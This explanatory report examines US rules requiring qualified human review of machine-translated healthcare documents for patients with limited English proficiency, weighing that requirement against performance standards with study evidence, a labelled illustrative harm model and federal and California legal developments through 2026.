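# Human review or performance standards for AI translation in healthcare

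## Language access, machine translation and two ways to regulate it

Language access means providing interpreters, translated documents and similar help to patients with limited English proficiency (LEP), whose main language is not English and who have limited ability to read, write, speak or understand it. In the United States, hospitals, clinics and insurers that receive federal money must give these patients free and accurate language help. Machine translation, which is translation by software, could now provide much of the written help, but federal rules require a qualified human translator to check its output when it is used for important health documents.

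Some researchers ask whether the rules should let an AI translation system skip human review once it has passed a quality test. Translators are scarce, and many patients go home with instructions in English that they cannot read. But a wrong translation of a dose or a warning sign can hurt someone, and the patient would have trouble noticing the mistake. Which concern should carry more weight depends a good deal on quantitative evidence, and several of the available estimates are poor.

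### How many people, and what they receive

Published counts of people with limited English proficiency (LEP) range from about 25 million to 28.5 million, mostly because they use data from different years. The usual source is the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large yearly household survey. *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026), from the health-policy organisation KFF, reports 25.7 million people in 2021 and 28.5 million in 2024, or 9% of people aged five and over. The 27.3 million that some papers give is the 2023 figure, from KFF's *Designating English as the Official Language of the United States* (2025). Papers that say "over 25 million" are mostly repeating an older count.

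All these figures rest on people's own rating of how well they speak English. According to the notes to the Migration Policy Institute's *Number and Share of Limited English Proficient (LEP) Persons, by State, 1990-2024*, the survey covers people who use another language at home, and anyone who rates their spoken English below "very well" counts as having LEP. The survey doesn't test reading, so the total includes some people who can read an English leaflet and doesn't show how many could read one in their own language.

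KFF lists consent forms, intake forms and discharge instructions among the documents that healthcare providers must translate. Most of the research has been on discharge instructions, the written directions on medicines, warning signs and follow-up that a patient takes home from hospital. In 2022, KFF found translated applications for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, on the websites of 39 of 50 states, but only 13 states had one in any language besides Spanish. Few patient portals, the websites where people read test results and message their doctors, offer languages besides English and Spanish. HealthDay's *Three in 10 Hospitals Offer Patient Portal Access in English Only* (2025) describes a study of 514 hospitals, of which 29.4% had a portal in English only and 59.7% in English and Spanish only. Just 4.7% offered the most common local language after those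 two.

Among patients who preferred a language other than English, just 8% went home with discharge instructions written in it, according to *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026). (Some papers use "non-English language preference" in place of LEP; it describes the preference the hospital has on record, not a measured ability.) The figure comes from a single safety-net hospital in New England, where *Evaluating the quality and equity of patient hospital discharge instructions* (Austad, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined 200 discharge records from 2017 to 2022. Half belonged to patients who preferred English, all of whom received instructions in English. The other half consisted of 20 records each for Spanish, Haitian Creole, Cape Verdean Creole, Vietnamese and a mixed group of other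 languages. Four Spanish speakers, two Haitian Creole speakers, one Cape Verdean Creole speaker and one Vietnamese speaker received instructions in their language, but no one in the mixed group did.

So 8% is eight people. Even if this had been a simple random sample, the usual 95% interval would run from about 4% to 15%. Spanish speakers did best and made up a fifth of the group, but they are 63% of people with LEP nationally, so a sample in national proportions might well have given a higher figure. But other hospitals may do worse, because this one, as Austad and colleagues note, has a national reputation for health equity. They say that "anecdotally" the problem is nearly universal, as earlier surveys of hospitals had not collected the data.

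A second study, *Unveiling the gaps* (Jiang, Sats and colleagues, 2025), reports a much higher share. In two New York emergency departments, observers followed 175 patients, 73 of whom preferred a language other than English. About half of those 73 patients' discharge documents were not in their preferred language, but the paper is inconsistent about the exact figure. The abstract puts it at 55%, while the results section gives 55% as the share that *were* in the preferred language. The discussion mentions "almost half" going without, which fits the results section.

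Part of the gap between 8% and one half probably comes from what each team counted. Hospital record systems often hold ready-made sheets on common conditions in a few languages, including Spanish and Chinese, which were the languages of 50 of the 73 patients in New York. Austad and colleagues, by contrast, looked at the summary that the clinician writes for the individual patient. Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* that a clinician can print a Spanish sheet on colds in seconds, but no ready-made sheet can tell a patient to come to the eye clinic on Thursday at eight with the records from another hospital. The shortage is worst for text written for individual patients. Neither the New York study nor Austad's supports a national rate.

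### Translators, interpreters and software

Different professionals translate written text and interpret speech, and hospitals have far better access to interpreters than to translators. Taira and colleagues point out that most US hospitals can reach an interpreter by phone, but emergency departments often have no way to request a written translation. Even hospitals with translators face delays. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, report that a translation takes 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional circumstances and commonly several days, which is longer than a patient who is ready to leave will wait.

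Translation software comes in two kinds. A dedicated translation system (neural machine translation) only converts text from one language to another. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, interprets and produces language more generally, and translation is one of its many uses. Lopez, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare*, describe dedicated systems as weak on specialised terms and long passages. According to the paper, language models use more of the surrounding context and can also simplify a text while translating it, but they sometimes "hallucinate", producing plausible statements with no basis in the original.

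What this looks like on the page is clearer from the small test by Wu and colleagues. They had ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate put four sets of emergency discharge instructions into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese, and professional translators scored the results without knowing which tool had produced them. Average quality was close, at 3.79, 3.60 and 3.50 out of 5. The translators found potentially harmful output from Copilot and Google Translate, in the handling of abbreviations and the explanation of diagnoses or results, and none from ChatGPT-4. Their comments also list other mistakes. In the Albanian instructions on bleeding in pregnancy, Google Translate turned "dates" into "appointments", which the translators called confusing. ChatGPT-4 dropped the word "fetal" from "fetal heart rate" in the same instructions, and that did not count as harmful. A reader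 may wonder why. Deciding what is a critical error, one that changes the meaning in a way that could harm the patient, takes judgement, and any rule that sets a permitted number of them inherits the difficulty. (The tools were the public versions of September 2024, several generations behind current ones, so the scores themselves say little about today's software.)

Translation quality also varies by language. A low-resource language has little digital text for a model to learn from, however many people speak it. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) classifies languages as high-resource if they make up more than 1% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and low-resource if they make up less than 0.1%. Tagalog and Haitian Creole are both low-resource by this measure, although Tagalog is the third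 most common non-English language in US homes, after Spanish and Chinese, according to USAFacts' *How many people speak a language other than English at home*.

Many of the same languages are short of qualified translators, and the two shortages plausibly share a cause. Professional translators produce the paired texts, in English and another language, that are most useful for training translation software. Where few people are paid to translate, there are few such texts and few translators to hire. There are also too many languages for any hospital to keep a translator on call for each. Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese, Tagalog and Arabic together cover about 77% of people with LEP, according to KFF's figures, which leaves more than six million people who speak other languages. The U.S. Census Bureau's *New Data on Detailed Languages Spoken at Home* (2025) covers more than 500 languages and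 language groups.

The shortage of translators affects testing as well as review, because someone who knows both languages has to judge whether a Somali or Haitian Creole translation is right. Anyaegbuna and colleagues give the lack of such experts as a reason to score translations automatically. Testing still requires less of translators' time, since a few can do it in a limited period and repeat it when the software changes, while review requires a translator for every document.

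### A required step or a required result

The federal rule is a human-review requirement, under which a qualified human translator must check the machine's output. A qualified translator has shown proficiency in both written languages and works accurately, impartially and by the profession's ethical principles. In practice, the check usually includes correcting the output, known as post-editing. The rule sets no limit on how many errors may remain afterwards.

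A performance-based standard instead sets a result that the translation system must achieve and lets the hospital or software company decide how to achieve it. A hospital could still employ reviewers, but it could also drop them if the software met the standard without them.

A rule that requires human review is easy to enforce because an inspector can check whether a translator looked at the document. But review guarantees little about the outcome if the translator is tired or trusts the software too much. Lopez and colleagues worry enough about this to suggest occasionally asking translators to justify leaving a sentence unedited. If the rule instead requires a result, the regulator has to choose what to measure, such as translators' ratings of accuracy, the rate of critical errors, or what patients understand after reading. A translation can do well on one measure and poorly on another,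 so a poor choice rewards the wrong thing. In *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare*, Briva-Iglesias (2026) reviews the research and criticizes evaluations for tending to focus on the quality of the text and neglect whether patients understand it and act correctly. Austad and colleagues found that even the English originals were written at an eighth- to ninth-grade level, above the sixth-grade level that the American Medical Association recommends, and a perfectly faithful translation would keep that difficulty.

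A rule can also combine human review with performance standards. Lopez and colleagues want federal regulators to set acceptable error rates and the qualifications a model must meet, and to specify when software may work independently and when human review stays mandatory. They also advise hospitals to keep translators in charge of the final version, so they are not proposing to abolish human review. Under a combined rule, software that meets the standards would no longer need human review, perhaps for one language and one type of document at a time.

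Someone then has to decide what counts as passing. No experiment can prove that two methods are exactly equal, so researchers often try to show noninferiority, which means that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Martos and colleagues used a margin of 0.2 points on a five-point scale. Suppose, with invented scores, that professional translations average 4.5 and machine translations 4.4. The gap of 0.1 is an estimate from a sample, so the researchers also calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true gap. If the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.18, the machine passes because even the largest plausible gap is inside the margin, although it is very probably a little worse than the professionals. If a smaller study finds the same gap with an interval from −0.10 to 0.30, the machine does not pass, because the true gap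 could plausibly be larger than 0.2. An ordinary statistical test would show "no significant difference" in the smaller study, but that result does not rule out a gap larger than the margin.

Setting the margin involves a value judgement that is easy to miss. On a five-point scale, the average falls by 0.2 if one passage in twenty drops from the best score to the worst and the others are unchanged. On the scale Martos and colleagues used for errors, the worst score means that the patient comes to harm. A margin on the average score therefore does rather little to rule out rare, serious mistakes, and a regulator concerned about them would want a separate limit.

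Whether machine translation is noninferior also depends on what it is compared with. Researchers normally compare it with professional translation, which is the right comparison for patients who would otherwise get one, but many patients would otherwise receive the text only in English.

### The trade-off in numbers

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that under a human-review requirement a share *r* of patients receive a reviewed translation, and that a fraction *q* of those translations contain a critical error. Each such error does harm *B*. The remaining patients receive English, at harm *A* each. The average harm per patient is then *rqB* + (1 − *r*)*A*. If the hospital drops review, everyone receives a machine translation, a fraction *p* of these contain a critical error, and the average harm is *pB*. Dropping review does less harm when

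*pB* < *rqB* + (1 − *r*)*A*.

The numbers that follow are invented. Critical errors occur in 1% of reviewed translations (*q*) and 5% of unreviewed ones (*p*), and each error does five times the harm of an English document (*B* = 5*A*). If 1,000 patients receive unreviewed translations, 50 of them receive a critical error, for a total harm of 250*A*.

If review is kept but reaches only 10% of patients, one of the 100 reviewed translations has a critical error, which adds 5 units. The other 900 patients receive English documents, which adds 900 units. The total is 905, so dropping review is much better. If reviewed translations reach 90% of patients, nine critical errors add 45 units and the 100 English documents add 100. The total is 145, so dropping review is worse. The two policies have equal totals when about 79% of patients receive a reviewed translation.

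There is a third policy, which is to review whatever the translators can manage and send the rest out unreviewed.

| Share receiving a reviewed translation | Review required, English for the rest | Review dropped for all | Review where possible, unreviewed for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 905 | 250 | 230 |
| 50% | 525 | 250 | 150 |
| 90% | 145 | 250 | 70 |

*Units of harm per 1,000 patients, from invented numbers.*

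On these assumptions, the third policy does better than both of the others at every share in the table. However, this advantage might not last. A hospital that is allowed to send out unreviewed translations has less reason to pay for translators, and as the reviewed share shrinks, the figures in the last column move towards 250, the figure in the column before it.

The result depends most on the ratio of *B* to *A*, for which the evidence is also thinnest. If a critical error does 20 times the harm of an English document, a 5% rate of critical errors does as much harm as giving everyone English, and no shortage of translators, however severe, can justify dropping review. The ratio could be high because a patient who can't read a sheet at least knows to ask someone, while a patient given a fluent mistake does not. It could also be low, because a patient with an unreadable sheet misses every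 instruction on it. Neither Austad and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues tracked what happened to patients after they went home.

The model also leaves out differences between languages. The languages with the fewest translators, where *r* is lowest and the case for dropping review looks strongest, are often the ones in which software has made the most errors, so *p* is also high. A single national answer could easily be right for Spanish and wrong for Somali. Briva-Iglesias warns that care could become "more efficient and more unequal at the same time" if software improves services in the major languages but stays unreliable in the minor ones.

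Two omissions concern the patient who receives a document in English. An interpreter may read it aloud, which Taira and colleagues regard as the best course when no written translation is available. That lowers *A*. In the example with 10% reviewed, an interpreter would have to remove nearly three quarters of the harm of an English document for keeping the review to be the better policy. It is doubtful that interpreters achieve this, because the patient leaves with nothing to consult at home and interpreters are not always present. Jiang and colleagues found that 12% of spoken discharges for patients who preferred a language other than English did not take place in the preferred language, even though interpreters were on call day and night. In a study of children's emergency care by Gutman and colleagues, summarised in the review *Understanding how language barriers in the paediatric emergency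 care setting influences safety*, 31% of discharge conversations had no interpreter. An interpreter could also go through a machine translation with the patient and catch some of its errors, which would lower the harm from machine translation too.

The other omission is that a patient given an English sheet can photograph it and have a phone app translate it. If every patient did so, and the app were as accurate as the hospital's system, the review requirement would amount to the third policy in the table and would always do less harm than dropping review. It would lose part of that advantage if the app were less accurate, or if older and sicker patients did not use one. Some clinicians also turn to such tools. Jiang and colleagues heard of emergency staff who put instructions through Google Translate because they had no approved method. Unreviewed machine translation therefore already reaches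 some patients under a rule that forbids it, though nobody has recorded how much.

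## The US federal rule requiring human review

The human-review requirement is a single sentence of federal regulation, 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3). The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued it in May 2024 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the health-insurance law of 2010. Section 1557 bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, but it does not mention language. HHS reasons that a lack of English is often tied to national origin, so a hospital that makes no effort to communicate with Vietnamese speakers may be discriminating against Vietnamese people. Every language duty in the regulation depends on this reasoning, which has become somewhat less secure since 2025.

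### Three triggers and three documents

The rule appears under *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online code. A qualified human translator must review a machine translation when the underlying text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language. The regulation does not define "critical", "essential" or "complex", and paragraph (c)(3) does not list specific documents.

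A discharge sheet fairly clearly meets all three conditions. Even a sheet in very plain English, with no technical words, would need review because accuracy is essential for doses and warning signs.

A consent form also meets all three, most clearly the first, since accepting or refusing an operation is the patient's right. But a reviewed form does not replace the conversation about the operation. When HHS proposed the rule in 2022, it expected a surgeon to bring in an interpreter to discuss the risks and aftercare.

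The rule is unclear about appointment reminders. "Your appointment is on Tuesday 8 December at 9 a.m." contains nothing technical, but a wrong date can make the patient miss the visit, so a strict reader could say that accuracy is essential in any message with a date in it. On that reading, almost everything a hospital sends would need review, and the other two triggers would rarely matter. A looser reading would depend on how much harm a mistake could cause, so a reminder about a routine check-up would not need review but one about a first chemotherapy session would. HHS has not settled which reading is right. If the reminder also tells the patient to stop eating at midnight or to stop taking a blood thinner, it contains medical instructions and needs review on either reading. A hospital can avoid the question by having a translator translate the template once and letting its computer system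 fill in the date and time.

The preceding paragraph of the regulation, (c)(2), complicates this by requiring the hospital to use a qualified translator whenever the regulation requires a translation. In the explanation published with the final rule in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, HHS wrote that this duty applies whether a person or a machine produces the translation. It called the three triggers a minimum. A strict reading would allow unreviewed machine translation only for text the hospital had no duty to translate, such as a newsletter or a cafeteria menu. The exempt category may be smaller than the triggers suggest.

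The review requirement does not depend on the quality of the software. A system that made no critical errors in its last ten thousand documents needs the same review as one that makes an error on every page.

### Who must comply and who may review

The rule applies to "covered entities", which are organisations that receive financial assistance from HHS, health programmes that HHS runs itself, and bodies created under Title I of the Affordable Care Act, such as the insurance marketplaces. The National Health Law Program (2025), a legal advocacy organisation, says this covers virtually every organisation in the healthcare system. Federal assistance includes grants, loans, subsidies and contracts of insurance, but generally not tax-exempt status.

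The rule covers all operations of an organisation whose main business is healthcare or health insurance if any part of it receives federal money. In 2020, HHS had covered insurers only for the plans that received federal money. Under the 2024 rule, an insurer that sells Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run version of the federal insurance programme for older people, must also have a translator review the machine-translated letters it sends to customers on its unsubsidised plans. Insurers objected that this went beyond what Congress intended, but HHS was not persuaded.

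The rule does not cover some organisations. HHS understands that many employers' group health plans receive no federal assistance, and the rule may not cover a legally separate company within an insurance group either. A company that sells translation software and takes no HHS money has no duty under the rule, but the hospital that uses the software does.

The reviewer must be proficient in both written languages, handle any specialised vocabulary the text needs, and keep the patient's information confidential. The regulation does not require a degree, licence or certificate, so hospitals choose their own translators and decide how to test them. HHS added in its December 2024 guidance, *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557*, that an employee's own statement that they are proficient is not sufficient. A nurse who grew up speaking Tagalog may therefore review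 a discharge sheet only if the hospital has established that she can translate medical text. The same applies to interpreters, because HHS defines them by spoken language and translators by written language.

### How HHS arrived at the rule

HHS's 2016 and 2020 regulations under Section 1557 did not address machine translation. The human review requirement first appeared in a proposed rule, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2022), published in the Federal Register on 4 August 2022. HHS accepted that the technology had become more accurate and that hospitals were using it to offer more material in patients' languages, but it also cited evidence of harm. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several states and territories received complaints from people who could not sign up for a vaccine on machine-translated websites or who found the translated information confusing. HHS also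 cited a research review that found error rates in every study high enough to be "unacceptable for actual deployment in health settings".

The second point matters most to the argument, but the evidence for it was old. The proposal's footnotes, also in the Federal Register, identify the review as one by Dew and colleagues from 2018, four years before the proposal and six before the final rule. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after the proposal appeared, so none of the cited evidence concerns the kind of system that hospitals now consider using. For the general claim that inaccurate translation can have serious consequences, HHS cited six items, including the study of Google Translate by Taira and colleagues and an article from the technology site The Verge. One of the six, by Sendak and colleagues, is about getting machine learning products into clinical use, not about translating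 languages. Its title includes the phrase "a path for translation of machine learning products into healthcare delivery". The error does not weaken the case much, but it suggests that nobody checked the list carefully.

To justify review, HHS also needed evidence of how many errors a reviewer removes, but it offered none in that passage. (A section below describes a later experiment that compares edited with unedited translations.) HHS also did not compare the harm of a faulty machine translation with the harm of no translation, although one page of the proposal mentions hospital patients who did not receive important paperwork in their own language during the pandemic.

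HHS asked for public comments on machine translation in general, on "other possible approaches", and on whether to allow an exception for urgent situations. Many commenters supported the requirement. Some also wanted a qualified translator to check every machine translation and hospitals to tell patients whenever a machine had produced the text. One cited a state health department's website on which "the vaccine is not required" had become "the vaccine is not necessary" in Spanish. The translation reads well but turns a statement about the law into bad medical advice. Other commenters wanted the rule to allow for future technology and emergencies. Insurers and other providers pointed out that machine translation could save money.

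In the final rule of 6 May 2024, HHS answered that the technology was evolving but still carried "significant potential for error". It concluded that the three triggers fairly weighed "the convenience some may find in this technology" against how much depends on patients and clinicians understanding each other. It gave no other reason for not requiring review every time, and it cited no studies or figures on errors or costs. HHS recommended, but did not require, warning patients when no translator has reviewed the text, and it did not explain why it made the warning optional. It made no such recommendation for reviewed text, so a patient whose sheet a translator has corrected may never learn that software wrote the first version.

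HHS's word "convenience" fits a hospital that could pay a translator but would rather not. It fits badly when the patient would otherwise get an English sheet they can't read, which was the usual outcome at the New England hospital that Austad and colleagues studied. HHS may have thought that other parts of the regulation dealt with those patients, since every covered entity must take reasonable steps to give them meaningful access. But the department's account of the comments does not include the argument that unreviewed translation could reach more patients, and HHS did not answer that argument.

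One commenter worried that companies would add token human involvement to their software and call it review. HHS replied that any new technology must include review by a qualified translator to meet the rule. It also said it would monitor progress and revisit the regulation as needed, but it did not say what evidence would persuade it to change the rule.

The same section of the regulation, 92.201, already contains performance standards for a different technology. When a hospital provides an interpreter by video, paragraph (f) requires real-time, full-motion pictures without lags or blur, a sharp image large enough to show the faces of the interpreter and the other participant, and clear sound. HHS had dropped these standards in 2020, partly because it thought the cost of training and software outweighed the benefit. It restored them in 2024, having argued in the proposal that performance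 standards are necessary to prevent ineffective communication. So HHS did not object in principle to regulating a language technology by its results. But the video standards apply to the connection, and a qualified human still does the interpreting. They are also easier to check than the accuracy of a translation, because anyone in the room can see that a picture has frozen, but a nurse who doesn't read Somali can't tell that a Somali sentence is wrong.

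### The letter of December 2024

On 5 December 2024 the director of HHS's Office for Civil Rights, which enforces Section 1557, sent healthcare organisations a letter about their language duties and gave 5 July 2025 as the date by which they had to implement them fully. A footnote explains that the letter does not bind the public and only advises on how HHS understands the law. (Readers should not take their population figures from it. It gives 68 million people who speak another language at home and adds that 8.2% "of those" speak English less than very well. That would be about 5.6 million people, against KFF's 25.7 million for the same year. The 8.2% is almost certainly a share of the whole population.)

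The letter deals with two situations in which a patient may receive a machine translation that no translator has checked. One is an emergency. HHS repeats the final rule's example of an emergency medical technician who has to treat someone urgently and has no other language help available. Using machine translation may then be reasonable while somebody finds a qualified interpreter. A qualified translator must check the translation afterwards, "as soon as practicable". The check comes too late to prevent a mistake in the ambulance, but it can let the hospital correct a mistranslated allergy or a misunderstood symptom before the next decision.

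This allowance appeared in the final rule only through the example of the technician, who is speaking to the patient rather than writing. The letter is a little broader, because HHS refers to circumstances in which a translator cannot feasibly "proofread" a machine translation until the urgency has passed, and that could include a document. It is doubtful that this covers an ordinary discharge at two in the morning, since the patient is well enough to leave, the hospital can probably reach an interpreter by phone, and the lack of a translator at night is predictable. Yet a patient who leaves with a new prescription needs to understand it that same night. HHS gives no example of a situation between the ambulance and the routine document, although most of the difficult cases are of that kind.

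For text that meets none of the three triggers, HHS advises hospitals in its letter to warn patients that the translation may contain errors. But the letter mistakenly uses "or" in defining this exempt text. It describes the text as not critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access, not requiring accuracy, "or" containing no complex, non-literal or technical language. Read literally, this would exempt an instruction such as "take two tablets, not three" just because its wording is plain. Under the regulation, any one trigger makes review compulsory, so exempt text must avoid all three. The regulation prevails because the letter is not binding, but a hospital administrator who read only the letter could easily get the rule wrong.

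The benefit of a warning is uncertain. Patients who read it know to be careful, but not which sentences might be wrong. It would be more useful with a phone number for reaching an interpreter, which HHS does not mention in this passage.

### What the rule leaves unclear

The regulation requires a translator to "review" the translation. HHS used "checked" in the final rule and "proofread" in the letter, adding that the purpose is to ensure accuracy. These words can describe different amounts of work. A proofreader may read only the Vietnamese text, and would then miss a fluent sentence with the wrong dose in it. To find such an error, the translator has to compare every line with the English. Paragraph (c)(3) does not specify which kind of review is necessary. It also sets no minimum time, requires no signature or record, and does not specify what should happen if the translator and the doctor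 disagree.

Paragraph (b) partly fills the gap by requiring language services to be accurate and timely as well as free. HHS wrote in the final rule that inaccurate or incomplete translations may violate this paragraph. If a reviewer skims a discharge sheet and misses a tenfold error in a dose, the hospital has arguably satisfied (c)(3), because a qualified translator reviewed the text, but may still have violated (b). The federal rule therefore requires accuracy as well as human review. But it sets no measure of accuracy, and HHS has not said how many errors of what kind would violate it.

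Accuracy also depends on the reader. HHS noted that a Spanish word can mean different things to people from Puerto Rico and Mexico, and it called cultural competence a key factor in accurate translation. But it declined to require that translators come from the community they serve. A translator from Madrid can therefore qualify to review a sheet for a patient from rural Guatemala, and the hospital has to judge whether that is good enough.

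HHS also does not discuss whether a reviewed translation can be reused without another review, although this affects the cost of compliance more than almost anything else in the rule. If a translator has approved a standard paragraph on wound care and the hospital prints that same paragraph for the next hundred patients, one review plausibly covers all of them. But a large language model that translates the paragraph afresh each time may word it differently, and the earlier approval is then little evidence that the new version is accurate.

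HHS interprets its definition of machine translation as covering both spoken and written communication, even though the definition calls it "text-based". It also requires a translator to check an emergency conversation afterwards. The translator can do this only if the device has kept a record of what both people said, and HHS does not require one.

The biggest gap concerns languages for which the hospital can find no qualified translator. Paragraph (c)(3) has no exception for scarcity. One commenter raised the similar problem of patients who speak a rare dialect for which no interpreter can be found despite the provider's best efforts. HHS's reply discussed when relatives may interpret but did not address the rare dialect. Another commenter described a small rural provider looking for an interpreter at midnight on a Saturday. HHS answered that it may consider location and timing when it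 judges whether the provider took "reasonable steps". But that flexibility may not extend to machine translation, because the requirement for it uses the word "must", while "reasonable steps" comes from the general duty in paragraph (a), the only duty mentioned in the paragraph on evaluating compliance.

A hospital in this position can search more widely, since a translator may work from anywhere. If it finds no one, it can wait, but a translation that arrives a week after the patient went home is hardly timely. HHS refused to set a time limit for language help, saying that no single definition would suit every situation, but it does say the help should come early enough to avoid effectively denying the patient the service. The hospital can also have an interpreter read the English sheet aloud in the patient's language. In its 2022 proposal, HHS accepted that this might be reasonable for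 a generic brochure, though a patient's own medication instructions are different.

A hospital that gives a patient the machine translation with a warning would violate the plain wording of (c)(3). No equally specific provision prohibits giving the patient only the English sheet, though doing so might violate the general duty, depending on what counts as reasonable. The regulation is therefore stricter about giving patients an unreviewed translation than about giving them nothing they can read. HHS seems unlikely to have intended this, but a cautious hospital lawyer would notice it and would probably advise using the English sheet and a phone interpreter.

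### Where the law stands in December 2026

Four federal actions since March 2025 concern language access. None changes the human-review requirement, though the most recent may have weakened the legal argument for it.

On 1 March 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14224, which made English the official language of the United States. It revoked an August 2000 order that had directed federal agencies to plan for people with LEP and to issue guidance to the organisations they fund. The new order let agency heads decide which services to keep offering in other languages. A president can't repeal Section 1557 by order because Congress enacted it, and the regulation under it stands until HHS amends it or a court strikes it down. Paragraph (c)(3) was still in the eCFR on 20 July 2026.

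The Justice Department followed the order in July 2025 with guidance telling federal agencies to reduce multilingual services they consider non-essential and encouraging responsible use of AI and machine translation. NILC's *Trump Administration’s Attempts to Dismantle Language Access Do Not Erase Civil Rights* (2025), a commentary from an immigrants' rights organisation, states the main objection in its title. The guidance was addressed to federal agencies and could not amend an HHS regulation. Section 1557 also covers health programmes that the federal government runs, so if HHS followed the guidance and used AI to translate a notice about someone's Medicare benefits, a qualified translator would still have to review it.

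On 22 October 2025, in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, a case brought by fifteen states, a federal court in Mississippi voided parts of the 2024 rule nationwide. The court struck out certain provisions only to the extent that they extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS listed the affected provisions in a notice in the Federal Register (2026) on 2 June, and section 92.201 is not among them. According to the notice, the other provisions "remain in force", though news of the ruling may have led some hospitals to think that the whole rule had gone.

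The fourth action concerns Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. For decades, HHS's Title VI regulations covered disparate impact, meaning policies that treat everyone alike but harm one group more, whether or not anyone intended it. Language is a standard example, since a hospital that gives every patient the same English sheet harms those who can't read it. On 23 July 2026 HHS announced a rule that ends liability for disparate impact under Title VI and keeps it only for intentional discrimination. The Department of Justice (2025) had rescinded portions of its own Title VI regulations the previous December to carry out the same executive order. *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026), by LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older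 people, notes that HHS issued its rule without first inviting public comment and that the rule took effect immediately.

The human-review requirement is in a different regulation under a different statute, and the July rule does not change its wording. A patient or an inspector can show that a hospital broke (c)(3) without proving a disparate impact. They only need to show that the hospital used a machine-translated discharge sheet that no qualified translator reviewed.

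The indirect effect is harder to judge. Section 1557 takes its grounds of discrimination from older civil rights laws, including national origin from Title VI. When HHS explained in 2024 why Section 1557 covers language, it cited *Lau v. Nichols*, a 1974 Supreme Court case about Chinese-speaking pupils in San Francisco whose schools taught them in a language they did not understand. The Court relied on the part of the Title VI regulations that dealt with discriminatory effects. HHS has now removed that part and says that it went beyond the statute. A hospital or a state could argue that Section 1557 can't require more than Title VI does, and that a hospital with too few translators does not intend to discriminate. The Mississippi court reasoned similarly about sex discrimination when it held that HHS had read too much into the law that Section 1557 takes that ground from.

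Defenders of the requirement have decent replies. Congress passed Section 1557 as a separate law specifically for healthcare, and HHS confirmed in June 2026 that the rest of the rule was in force. A hospital that keeps giving English documents to patients it knows can't read English may also be showing something close to intent. It is hard to predict how a court would decide, but the requirement looks more open to challenge than it did in 2024. States can keep or add their own duties whatever happens to the federal ones, as California has.

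HHS's Office for Civil Rights enforces the rule. It investigates complaints, reviews organisations' compliance and usually seeks a voluntary settlement first. In the July announcement, it promised to continue enforcement against intentional discrimination and to treat statistical disparities as one kind of evidence of intent. It did not say how it would handle a hospital that failed to have a translation reviewed without intending to discriminate. Patients are also unlikely to report such cases, because someone who receives a fluent discharge sheet in Vietnamese has no reason to suspect that a machine translated it, and the rule does not require the hospital to tell them.

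## California's rules and early hospital use

About 6.4 million Californians, or 17.2%, speak English less than "very well", and some of the state's hospitals now use AI to draft translations for them. *AI and Language Access in Health Care* (Haynes, 2026) describes this use. The California Health Care Foundation, a non-profit that works on care for people with low incomes, published the study in March. Haynes, a consultant, reviewed the literature and interviewed state officials, health-system leaders, advocates and AI translation vendors, mostly in autumn 2025. The six case studies cover a children's hospital, a county health system, a community clinic, a network of health centres, an insurer and the state's health agency. Haynes did not test any translations, so the pilots' figures on accuracy and savings come from the organisations using the software or from its vendors.

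### What the state requires

Medi-Cal, California's Medicaid programme, covers many of its members through insurers called managed care plans. The California Department of Health Care Services tells these plans in *All Plan Letter 25-005* (2025) to use a qualified translator for written content, and a footnote repeats the federal rule on reviewing machine translation. A plan must translate its member information into any language that is the main language of at least 3,000 eligible people in its area, or of 5% of them if that is fewer. The same applies to any language with at least 1,000 speakers in one ZIP code or 1,500 in two adjoining ones. Speakers of languages below these thresholds are entitled to an interpreter, but the letter doesn't guarantee them a translated handbook.

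"Member information" includes newsletters, surveys and reminders about appointments and immunisations, as well as the handbook and letters refusing treatment. A Medi-Cal plan therefore needs a qualified translator for all of these.

The state's health agency has a similar policy for its own departments. *CalHHS Language Access Policy* (Torres, 2025) requires a qualified human reviewer to check every AI translation of a vital document before the public sees it. Departments have to translate these documents into only five languages (Spanish, Chinese, Tagalog, Vietnamese and Korean) because the agency decided it could not afford more. Haynes reports that the agency is testing AI translation into more than a dozen languages. The software can evidently draft in more languages than the state requires, but each extra language would need a reviewer.

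In 2025 the legislature tried to copy the federal rule into state law for all health plans and insurers. The bill's author argued that Californians could not trust the federal government to keep the rule, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 843* (2025). The bill allowed machine translation "when a qualified translator is unavailable", but it also copied the three federal triggers for a qualified translator's review, with no exception for scarcity. A plan with a vital letter to send and no Khmu translator would still have needed one to review the machine translation. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 1 October 2025, calling it unnecessary because the state already had comprehensive language laws, according to his message in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2025).

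The veto of AB 843 would matter more if the federal rule were repealed or struck down. The Medi-Cal letter cites that rule for both the duty to use a qualified translator and the definition of one, so the state would have to decide whether to keep them. AB 843 covered insurers but not hospitals, whose duty to have a translator check machine-translated discharge sheets comes mainly from federal regulation.

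### Telling the patient instead

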